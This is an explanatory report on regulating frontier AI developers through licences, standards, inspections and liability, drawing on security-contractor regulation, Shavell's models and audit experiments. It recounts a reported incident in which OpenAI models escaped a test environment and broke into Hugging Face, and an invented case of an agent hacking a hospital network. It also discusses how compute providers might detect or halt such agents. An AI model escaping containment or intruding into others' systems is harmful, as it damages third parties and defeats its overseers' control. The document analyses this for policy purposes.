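# Licences, standards, inspections and liability for companies that build or run frontier AI

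## The companies, the four instruments and the comparison with security contractors

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision). Private companies build most of it, often on machines that other private companies own. Governments have four main instruments for holding these companies to account. A licence is official permission that a company needs before it acts and can lose. A conduct standard is a written statement of how a company should behave, which may be voluntary or required by law. An inspection is an outsider's check of a company's premises, records, staff or models, and is called an audit when a private assessor does it against set criteria. Liability is the duty to pay for a broken contract or for harm done.

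Governments used licences, standards, inspections and liability long before AI. Since the 1990s they have tried these instruments on security contractors, the private military and security companies that a state, an international body or a firm hires to guard, train, interrogate, supply or fight. People who write about AI regulation now look to that record for lessons. How well the lessons apply depends on who the AI companies are and what each instrument can do to them.

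### From chip maker to user

The supply chain begins with the companies that design and make chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC. Compute providers put the chips in data centres and sell access to them; Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are two of the largest. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models on that computing power. Business customers build the models into products or use them in their own work, and the user is at the end of the chain.

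*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lays out the chain in roughly this order but shows that many firms appear in several places. A cloud company may also train models and sell applications. The paper uses over 13,000 public documents to identify 37,472 links among 4,520 organisations. One entry records ByteDance, which develops its own models, using a licence from Microsoft to access OpenAI's models. The map is densest around the 36 model companies from which the search started, and it leaves out private deals, so it is a poor guide to who depends on whom the most. It does show that a rule for cloud companies will miss a developer that does the same thing in-house. For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes regulating AI partly through compute providers, counts a developer's own data centres as compute provision.

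The EU's AI Act avoids the difficulty by defining roles by what a company does. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses these definitions to sort the parties behind AI incidents, and adds the upstream provider, which supplied the part that failed. Under the Act, a business customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

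California, New York and Illinois use size instead. They call a model "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year counts as "large" and has heavier duties. People disagree about where to set both thresholds.

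Harm from AI usually appears where it is used, but regulating only the user may not be enough, because the user may know nothing of the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons for this. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when different companies' components interact. The paper would still give the regulated user the main responsibility, but would make suppliers responsible too. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), says instead that the frontier developer is often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that those who host or deploy the model may owe a share. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the paper is mostly about businesses that chose to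 use an AI system, while Lior was commenting on an agent that had escaped from its developer.

### The parts of an instrument

Scott, in *Organizational Variety in Regulatory Governance*, describes any system of control as a standard, a way of noticing departures from it and a way of correcting them. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability in nearly the same terms, as giving someone the right to hold others to standards, judge them and impose sanctions. An instrument that lacks one of these parts may achieve very little. Scott gives the example of thirteenth-century English statutes on the price and quality of bread, in which lawmakers gave little thought to who would check the loaves or punish the baker.

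| Instrument | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows from failure | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Legislature or licensing authority | The authority, when a company applies or renews | Refusal, suspension or loss of permission | Mainly before harm |
| Conduct standard | Government, industry body or the company itself | Nobody, unless another instrument supplies a checker | Lost reputation or membership; a penalty where the law requires the standard | Before harm |
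| Inspection | Whoever wrote the law, licence or standard | Public inspector or private auditor | A finding, on which someone else must act | Before or after harm |
| Contractual liability | The parties to the contract | The other party | Compensation, lost payment or lost work | Mainly after a breach |
| Tort liability | Courts and legislatures | The injured person, by suing | Compensation, sometimes an order to stop | After harm |

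The last column needs a qualification. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability always works after the fact, though the prospect of a sanction may deter people beforehand. They class requirements to get someone else's consent before acting as checks and balances instead. By that reading, refusing a licence is a check, and only withdrawing one is accountability. This distinction is sensible in constitutional theory, but it would put two powers of the same licensing office in different categories, and regulators have good reason to treat them as one instrument.

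Contract and tort differ in who can claim. A claimant in contract must show that they are a party to a valid agreement, as the legal guide LegalMatch explains. People who are harmed can claim in tort whether or not they signed anything. The usual ground is negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which applies to many defective products, the injured person need not prove carelessness. Courts were once reluctant to let outsiders sue over a badly performed contract because the two sides had no agreement with each other, but modern courts are readier to find a duty. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU has gone further for software, with a revised Product Liability Directive that extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components.

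### An agent in a hospital's network

An invented case helps to distinguish the four instruments. A frontier developer is testing a new agent on computers rented from a compute provider. The agent's task is to find security holes in a mock network. It finds one in the test environment itself, uses it to reach the open internet, and enters a hospital's network with a stolen password. While searching that network, it brings down the appointments system for a day. A patient whose treatment is delayed gets worse. Nobody told the agent to enter the hospital's network, and the hospital has never dealt with the developer.

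Much of this has already happened to a different victim. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), OpenAI models found a flaw on 9 July 2026 in the only software connecting their test environment to the outside world. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an intrusion of about 17,000 actions. California sued OpenAI in November, and its complaint listed hospital systems among the possible targets of such attacks, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

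**Licence.** The authority could refuse permission for the test until the developer had shown that the agent could not get out, or that a person was watching and could stop it. That helps only if the officials think to ask about the linking software. Once the agent is inside the hospital, a permit alone cannot stop it, and somebody has to switch off a machine. Heim and colleagues would give that job to the compute provider. In their proposal, compute providers secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules, which could include turning away unlicensed developers and disabling a system that behaves like a computer worm. Afterwards the authority can suspend or withdraw the licence, which could badly hurt the developer but would not compensate the hospital.

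A good **conduct standard** would have required the developer to isolate dangerous tests, keep logs and name the person with the power to halt the tests. During the break-in, the most useful part would have been the instruction on whom to call. Legal reporting deadlines are slower. Illinois, for example, gives developers 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe that a critical incident has occurred, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Either deadline could expire after a one-day outage had ended. Later, a court could judge the developer's care against the standard.

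**Inspection.** Inspectors could try to break out of the test environment before the agent does. Monitoring the test as it runs is difficult, at least for the compute provider. Heim and colleagues found that billing and basic technical data probably let a provider tell what type of job a customer is running, such as training a model or using one, and how much computing power it uses. Finer detail requires access to the customer's code and data. Without that access, a break-in at a hospital might look like any other job that uses a model. The provider's records are more useful after an attack, when investigators want to link it to a real customer. Finding the source can take time. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own models as the cause until days later.

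**Contractual liability.** The hospital has no contract, so it cannot claim under one. The compute provider's contract can forbid unauthorised access to other people's systems and let the provider suspend an account immediately. Suspension may be the fastest lawful way to stop the agent, since it needs neither a court nor a regulator, provided that someone at the compute provider notices what the agent is doing. Afterwards the provider can end the contract or claim its own losses. If the hospital had bought the agent to run its appointments, it could also claim, up to whatever limit it had agreed to.

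**Tort liability** could compensate the hospital and the patient. To prove negligence, they would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. Lior thinks that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the model's inner workings, as they might when a driverless car runs a red light. It is unclear whether a judge would treat an escaped agent the same way. The patient might also sue the hospital over its passwords, since lawyers interviewed for Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) said that victims might sue not only the developer but also the company that deployed an agent or the company it broke into. They said the defendants could then blame one another.

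Tort law could do little while the agent was loose, and beforehand it could only deter the developer through fear of having to pay damages. A public authority can also sue to change a company's future conduct. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that California is seeking orders that would change OpenAI's conduct, along with the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each proven violation. No court had ruled on the claims at the time of the report. Criminal law may be a weak substitute for either kind of suit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks US computer-crime law would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion if a person had carried it out, but no human operator directed it.

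### Why security contractors, and where the likeness stops

States come to depend on both security contractors and frontier AI companies for work that they cannot easily do themselves. Blackwater, an American security contractor, became a regular choice for moving US diplomats around Iraq. In September 2007, its guards killed seventeen civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad, as Lubin (2025) recounts in *AI Broke the Code*. Frontier AI has few possible suppliers, since only a handful of models pass the 10^26 threshold. The suppliers also know more than their supervisors. Mouratidi, in *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, reports that some states would like to take over all maintenance of the military AI they buy but admit that they lack the experts to do it.

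Both trades also cross borders. The Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding statement of the law on security contractors in armed conflict, divides responsibility among the state where a company is based, the state that hires it and the state where it works. The Stimson Center's *Private Actors, State Responsibility* (2024) recommends this arrangement, together with the International Code of Conduct that security firms sign, as a model for cyberspace. This arrangement only partly fits the hospital case. The developer's home state and the hospital's state are easy to identify, and the rented computers may be in a third. But no state hired the agent, so no government can threaten to stop paying, as one that hires guards can.

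The two industries are also converging, and some of the companies in the comparison already belong to both. RUSI's *From Drones to Data* describes security contractors that have moved from supplying people to supplying capability and control of data. Lubin's main example, Anduril, sells autonomous drones and surveillance towers.

Mouratidi, writing in July 2026, draws the most careful contrast with security contractors. The first difference is that AI companies make the important decisions early. Their choices about data, software and interfaces shape what a commander later sees on a screen, and their engineers may have made those choices in peacetime, far from any battlefield. The law of armed conflict has a test for whether a contractor's employee is taking a direct part in hostilities, but the question doesn't arise for an engineer designing a system in peacetime. Lubin concludes that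 duties should begin at the design stage, because harm can be built into a product before it ships. By that reasoning, the time to inspect in the hospital case was weeks before the break-in, when someone chose the software that linked the test environment to the internet.

The second difference is that the systems keep changing after the sale. Staff must monitor a model's performance, retrain it and act on user feedback, or it gets worse as conditions shift, and armies have begun to buy a basic version that the company then develops further. Mouratidi observes that this makes AI more like a service than conventional weapons are. That brings AI companies closer to security contractors, but it also complicates licensing, because regulators who license the March version of an agent may know little about the version running in June.

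The third point, which Mouratidi adopts from Lubin, is that the Code of Conduct for security contractors centres on "the physical presence of armed personnel". Many of the older rules and procedures are designed around such people, whom a company can vet and train and the police can arrest at the scene. There is no such person in the hospital. The people whose choices led to the break-in are at their desks, possibly in another country, and may learn of it from the news.

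## What economic and legal theory predicts for each instrument

The standard economic comparison of liability with rules set in advance is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. It considers four questions about any dangerous activity: whether the firm or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Regulation here means any rule that a firm must meet whether or not harm occurs, so it includes licences, compulsory standards and the inspections that back them up.

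Liability works well when the firm knows best how careful to be, because it leaves that decision to the firm. Regulation works better when the firm could not pay for the harm it caused or would probably escape a lawsuit, because a rule applies whatever the firm's wealth. Liability tends to cost less to run, since courts are needed only after an accident, while inspectors are paid every year. But each case can be expensive. Shavell counts legal services, the litigants' time and the running of the courts, and by one estimate only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims.

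For frontier AI, theory gives reasons to use both liability and regulation. A developer usually knows its models and its test environment better than any official, which favours liability. But the worst accidents could cost more than the developer owns, and victims may struggle to trace an attack to its source, as Hugging Face did for several days in July 2026. Both of these problems favour regulation.

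### A firm that cannot pay for the worst

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, reduces the firm's decision to one line of algebra. The firm spends x on care, and more care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident. An accident does harm H. The firm has assets A, and q is the chance that a court makes it pay. The firm chooses x to minimise

x + q · p(x) · min(A, H)

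where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) · H, which counts all the harm. The two sums are the same only if q is 1 and the firm's assets are at least as large as the harm.

An invented example shows how much less a developer can gain from extra care than society does. Suppose a developer can spend $1bn a year to cut the yearly chance of a $500bn disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $5bn to $2.5bn a year, so society saves $2.5bn for $1bn of spending. But the developer has only $100bn to lose. Even if a court is certain to hold it liable, its own expected loss falls only from $1bn to $0.5bn a year, which is too little to justify spending $1bn.

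The care saves the firm 0.5% of q × A, so it pays for itself once q × A reaches $200bn. That requires $200bn in assets or insurance if q is 1, and $400bn if q is 0.5. If q is below 0.4, no amount is enough, because the firm never owes more than $500bn. Insurance gives the firm a reason to take care if the insurer checks on it and lowers the premium by $1bn when it does, but not if the premium is flat.

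In the model, once the possible harm exceeds a firm's assets, the firm's care also stops rising with the size of that harm. A developer with $100bn in assets would take no more care to prevent a $500bn disaster than a $100bn one, if it had the same precautions to choose from in both cases.

A regulator could require the extra care. But in the model it cannot tell which firms are more dangerous, so it sets a single standard to suit the average. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. In Shavell's example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the firm, and the best single standard makes each firm spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard if each firm has $70,000 and faces a 65% chance of a lawsuit, but worse if each has $60,000 and faces a 50% chance.

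Often the best policy is to use both a standard and liability. The standard makes the less dangerous firms take more care, and the fear of paying damages pushes the more dangerous ones beyond it, so the regulator can set a lower standard ($76 instead of $86.12 in the $70,000 case). In the $60,000 case, liability is too weak to move any firm beyond the standard and adds nothing. The developer in the invented example is in much the same position. In theory, then, liability suits harms the developer could easily pay for, such as a day's outage at a hospital, and regulation suits disasters that would bankrupt it.

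Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the firms do not. If firms underestimate a danger they all share, a standard can correct the mistake, while under liability they would continue to act on their low estimate. An intelligence agency that knows what foreign attackers are planning might have this advantage over AI developers, even though it knows far less than they do about how their models work.

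If the only problem with liability is that victims may not sue, a tax could supplement it. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that the state should still rely on liability as far as it can and use a tax to cover harm for which nobody sues. However, the state must estimate the expected harm to set the tax, while a court only has to measure the harm that happened.

### Quality that a contract cannot specify

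Contracts have a different weakness. They can fix the price and the basic service, but some aspects of quality cannbe specified in terms a court could enforce. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) analyses how this affects whether a government should hire a company or use its own employees. A contractor who finds a way to cut costs keeps the savings, while the public bears any loss of unwritten quality. Government employees keep little of what they save, so they have less reason to cut corners but also less incentive to improve the service.

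The choice therefore depends on how much cost-cutting can damage quality and on how much innovation matters. Hart and his co-authors applied the argument mainly to prisons, where a company can save on guards' pay and training, which may lead to more violence. They thought the case for government employees was very strong for police and armed forces, and the case for private firms was strong for rubbish collection and weapons production.

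Military AI is hard to classify as either a product or a service. A state can test a finished weapon on delivery, but a model that its developer keeps retraining is closer to a service, as Mouratidi observed, and the buyer has to trust work that it never sees.

The hospital in the earlier example would have the same problem if it bought an agent to run its appointments. Its contract could require a set number of hours of security testing, but it could hardly require the testers to be imaginative. Suppose unimaginative testing saves the developer $10m and adds $30m to the hospital's expected losses. The developer still gains, unless the hospital finds out and takes its next contract elsewhere.

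### Who gains from a licence

A licensing body can keep firms out of a market, and the firms already in the market have the most to gain from influencing that body. Economists call the result regulatory capture. Public choice theory offers an explanation based on the personal interests of officials, politicians and lobbyists. As The American Prospect (1991) summarises the theory, an industry can use regulation to limit entry and turn itself into a cartel, as many licensed professions have done. Ordinary voters have little reason to stop this, because one vote is unlikely to achieve enough to justify the effort of learning about the issue.

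Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that regulators in technical fields find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do. He worries at least as much about the influence of other industries. Lawyers, doctors and media companies all have work to protect from AI, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review whatever an AI system produces in their field.

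It is less clear that AI companies want licences as a barrier to rivals. The think tank AEI notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, and that OpenAI or Anthropic could absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than a start-up could. AEI does not question his sincerity. In response to the general suspicion, Ball says that technology firms have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Capture theory predicts who would profit from a licence, so it cannot settle why a particular person asks for one.

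### Whether anyone could run the schemes

A well-meant scheme may be impossible to carry out. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, four popular proposals for the United States. They ask whether the technical methods each one needs exist and whether a public body could manage the work.

Disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs its own experts to verify what it receives. Registration would show the government which models exist, but the criteria for registering may not match how dangerous a model is, and officials would have to handle many entries and deal with firms that evade the rule. Licensing requires a safety standard that holds for every use of a model, which is difficult to define for a general-purpose system. According to an earlier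 summary of the work from Stanford HAI (2023), the university's AI institute, a licensing scheme would also need a dedicated agency, rules on eligibility and standards for tests before sale. Setting these up would take months, if not years. Licences could also make the public less safe if they stopped people with few resources from doing useful safety research.

Guha and colleagues view auditing more favourably than the other instruments they assess, calling it effective but expensive. Auditing depends on criteria that different auditors can apply in the same way, and on auditors staying independent, which is harder when the audited firm pays them.

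A feasible rule can also regulate the wrong thing. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training the names of four possible pandemic pathogens, and advice on obtaining them, within an hour. The report helped to inspire proposals to license or restrict language models. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia and asked whether controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more good. Their comparison covered only the chatbots of 2023, so it doesn't show what the models of 2026 can do. Where to place controls is still a fair question, and a government may well need them at more than one point.

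### Three proposals about liability

The dispute over liability is mostly about disasters too large for anyone to pay for and customers who misuse a model. Even Ball, who wants to protect developers from many lawsuits, accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers, and the hospital break-in is a case of that kind.

The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses the problem that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning money beyond compensation, after smaller accidents that a developer can afford. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them where an accident shows that the developer risked a much worse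 one, for which no court could make it pay. He would require developers to carry liability insurance as well.

The timing matters because punitive damages after the invented developer's $500bn disaster would change nothing, since the firm would already be bankrupt. Suppose the same $1bn of care also cuts the yearly chance of a $10bn accident from 2% to 1%. With ordinary compensation for that accident, the firm's total expected saving from taking care is $0.6bn, which is still too little. If the court adds $40bn in punitive damages for each such accident, the firm can pay the $50bn total out of its $100bn, and the expected saving rises to $1bn, which gives it reason to take care.

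However, the court has to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that did not happen to arrive at the $40bn, which gives up one of liability's advantages over a tax. The method also fails if no smaller accident comes before the disaster, or if the smaller accidents have unrelated causes. Compulsory insurance avoids that problem but requires insurers willing to provide cover. Ball recalls that uncertainty about American tort law in the 1980s left some companies, including vaccine and aircraft makers, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get it at all.

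The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, because the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, for which the law already imposes strict liability. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let others run and alter it) would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes that follow.

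In Shavell's terms, the bill raises q, the chance that the firm has to pay, but does less to raise A, the money available to pay. Even with q at 1, the developer with $100bn declined to spend the $1bn. The bill makes all the frontier developers behind a model jointly liable, so when there are several, a victim can pursue the richest, which adds to the money available. But it exempts compute providers and business customers, some of which are very rich, and the institute does not list compulsory insurance among the bill's key provisions. The exemption protects firms that could not have tested the model, but it also removes one reason for compute providers to watch for trouble.

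The bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability, so a developer could not make its customers pay for a catastrophe. Limits on liability in ordinary customer contracts are a separate matter.

Ball thinks liability is the wrong tool for misuse by customers. He regards AI as a basic technology like the telephone, and nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used its lines. Courts often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, but he argues that almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. In his view, lawyers would pursue the richest company in the chain, whoever was most to blame, and judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real standards. The institute compares AI with explosives and reaches the opposite conclusion. Neither comparison is exact. Explosives have far fewer uses than AI, and a telephone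 company does not design what the swindler says, whereas a developer trains its model and can teach it to refuse some requests.

Ball's alternative is for a government commission to license several private bodies, each of which would write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. A developer that chose to join and passed would have a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could withdraw that body's licence, which would immediately end the protection of every developer it had certified.

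That last threat may be too severe to use, since it would punish careful developers because of a careless one. The market would also be tiny, since Ball and a co-author count only five to ten American firms that develop frontier AI. A certifying body might therefore depend on fees from one or two of them. If each body had to put up money that it would forfeit for bad work, it would have more to lose than future fees.

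Economic theory offers some support for a safe harbour. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that courts make mistakes and that society gains more from a firm's work than the firm does. Fear of mistaken judgments then keeps useful firms out of the market. A regulator can reassure them by deciding in advance who needs to take precautions. In their model, compliance should protect a firm completely if society gains from the firm's work even when the firm is careless. Otherwise, compliance should only reduce the damages.

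In the running example, a careless developer causes $5bn of expected harm a year. The rule favours full protection if the developer's work is worth $6bn a year to society, and lower damages if it is worth $4bn. But Schwartzstein and Shleifer set aside firms that cannot pay, the case that worries Weil.

A full safe harbour also loses part of the benefit Shavell found in combining standards with liability. A developer that knows of a danger the standard doesn't cover no longer faces ordinary negligence claims over it. Ball allows for weaker versions, such as one that protects developers only when the damage is below $500m, or one that presumes they took reasonable care unless a claimant proves otherwise. These would keep more of the incentive to deal with such dangers, though Ball expects the second might deter some firms from joining.

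### Companies or models

Any licence or standard needs a rule about whom it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the rule should pick out companies instead of models. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1bn a year on research into general-purpose AI. They disagree about the role of tort law, so their proposal does not depend on Ball's safe harbour.

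The main target of criticism is the threshold based on training computation, such as the 10^26 operations used in several state laws. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that line yet beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, partly by using more computing power on each question after training. The total is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include computation used to generate artificial training data or a training run that failed and was restarted. A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

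Many risks also come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff or run an experimental agent on a weak test network. A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would have missed the hospital break-in, which happened during a test. Shavell's model also gives the proposal some support, because a uniform standard does least damage when the firms under it are alike, and a handful of very large developers are probably more alike than all the firms that build or adapt AI models. A high spending threshold would spare start-ups too, at least until they grew, which partly answers the worry that licences protect incumbents.

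Companies might split their research among subsidiaries to stay below the $1bn spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they lack a good answer to a second objection, which is that if dangerous abilities become cheap, small developers could cause great harm while spending far less than $1bn. They suggest heavy spending on protecting infrastructure in response.

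The laws of California and Illinois are already a compromise, because they combine training computation with revenue. But they do not cover a firm that never trains a model above the computing threshold, however much it spends.

### The limits of the models

The worked example depends on how much the extra care reduces the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If spending the extra $1bn cut the yearly chance only from 1% to 0.9%, expected harm would fall by $0.5bn, and the developer would be right to refuse. No record of frontier AI disasters exists to help choose between 0.5% and 0.9%, and experts disagree about whether 1% is too high or too low. The algebra does show which facts matter, and that a firm's lack of assets always weakens its incentive to take care.

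In Shavell's basic model, a firm knows its own risks and weighs every dollar of expected loss equally. Real managers may be overconfident and take too little care, or may fear bankruptcy more than the expected loss warrants and take too much. They may also skimp on care because a rival is about to release a better AI system. The basic model omits this pressure because it treats each firm's decision separately.

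Shavell warned against reading too much into the rough match he found between his theory and existing law, since interest groups and other factors also shape what governments do. The same caution applies to the theories of contracting and capture. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny explain why a contractor might profit from poor work, but some contractors do good work anyway, out of professional pride or to win the next contract. Capture theory does not predict how often a licensing office will give in to pressure from industry.

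## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors

Guha and colleagues worried that auditors would lose their independence if the audited firm paid them. Economists have tested that worry, and other questions about inspection, in much older industries. The best tests assign new auditors or extra inspections to firms at random, so any later difference between those firms and the rest probably comes from the auditor or the inspection. The studies below looked at polluting factories in India and dangerous workplaces in the United States.

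### Who picks and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly $800, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

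Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They chose the plants by lot and left the others under the old rules for comparison. The new arrangement ran for two years:

1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
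2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

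Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants that were under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne dust, the auditors reported 73% of readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore cannot be due only to more honest firms signing up.

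Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules about six months after the last audit visit. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. That is more than the legal limit of 30, but the average plant was so far over the limit that it would still have failed. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

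The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit, so honest reports put the plants with the highest readings at the greatest risk.

The experiment's main weakness is that it changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to think that those readings were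 genuine. Two years may be too short to see whether auditors learn to collude with the people who check them.

### Where to send inspectors

The same economists ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better than the rest.

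The likely reason is that many of the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year, but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model these choices, and estimated that the visits officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling inspections did little. The officials also had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

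Random selection helped in the experiment on auditors, because polluters who could choose their own auditor had a reason to pick a lenient one. It wasted effort in the experiment on inspections, where it took the choice of plants away from officials who had some idea which ones had problems.

Random inspections seem to have achieved more in California, where the workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had no such inspection. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

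The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, so a visit can appear to cause injuries when it has only led the firm to record them. Reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after large fines for bad record-keeping in the late 1980s.

The California study found no sign that safety inspections destroy jobs, as their critics say they do. Slightly fewer of the inspected firms went out of business (4.4%, against 5.6%), but the difference could easily be chance. The estimated effects on employment and payroll were close to zero and fairly precise. The estimate for sales was much less precise, and the data are compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

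Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but reviewers at the US Department of Labor called it a well-conducted non-experimental study and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The inspecting agency had picked firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been eligible, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors could also skip a firm that had been picked, and some of the skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. The reviewers were reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

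The three researchers later studied a federal programme with a full record of its lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell 3% over four years among the workplaces the lottery chose, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The researchers found no significant effect on business, good or bad.

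The 3% probably understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not chosen within the next three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection in the programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where a visit would help most. Picking those likely to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

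### Publicity

An inspection can also influence firms the inspector never visits, if they hear about it. In 2009 the federal safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about workplaces that broke safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, the releases covered fines of at least $40,000 and went to local media and trade publications.

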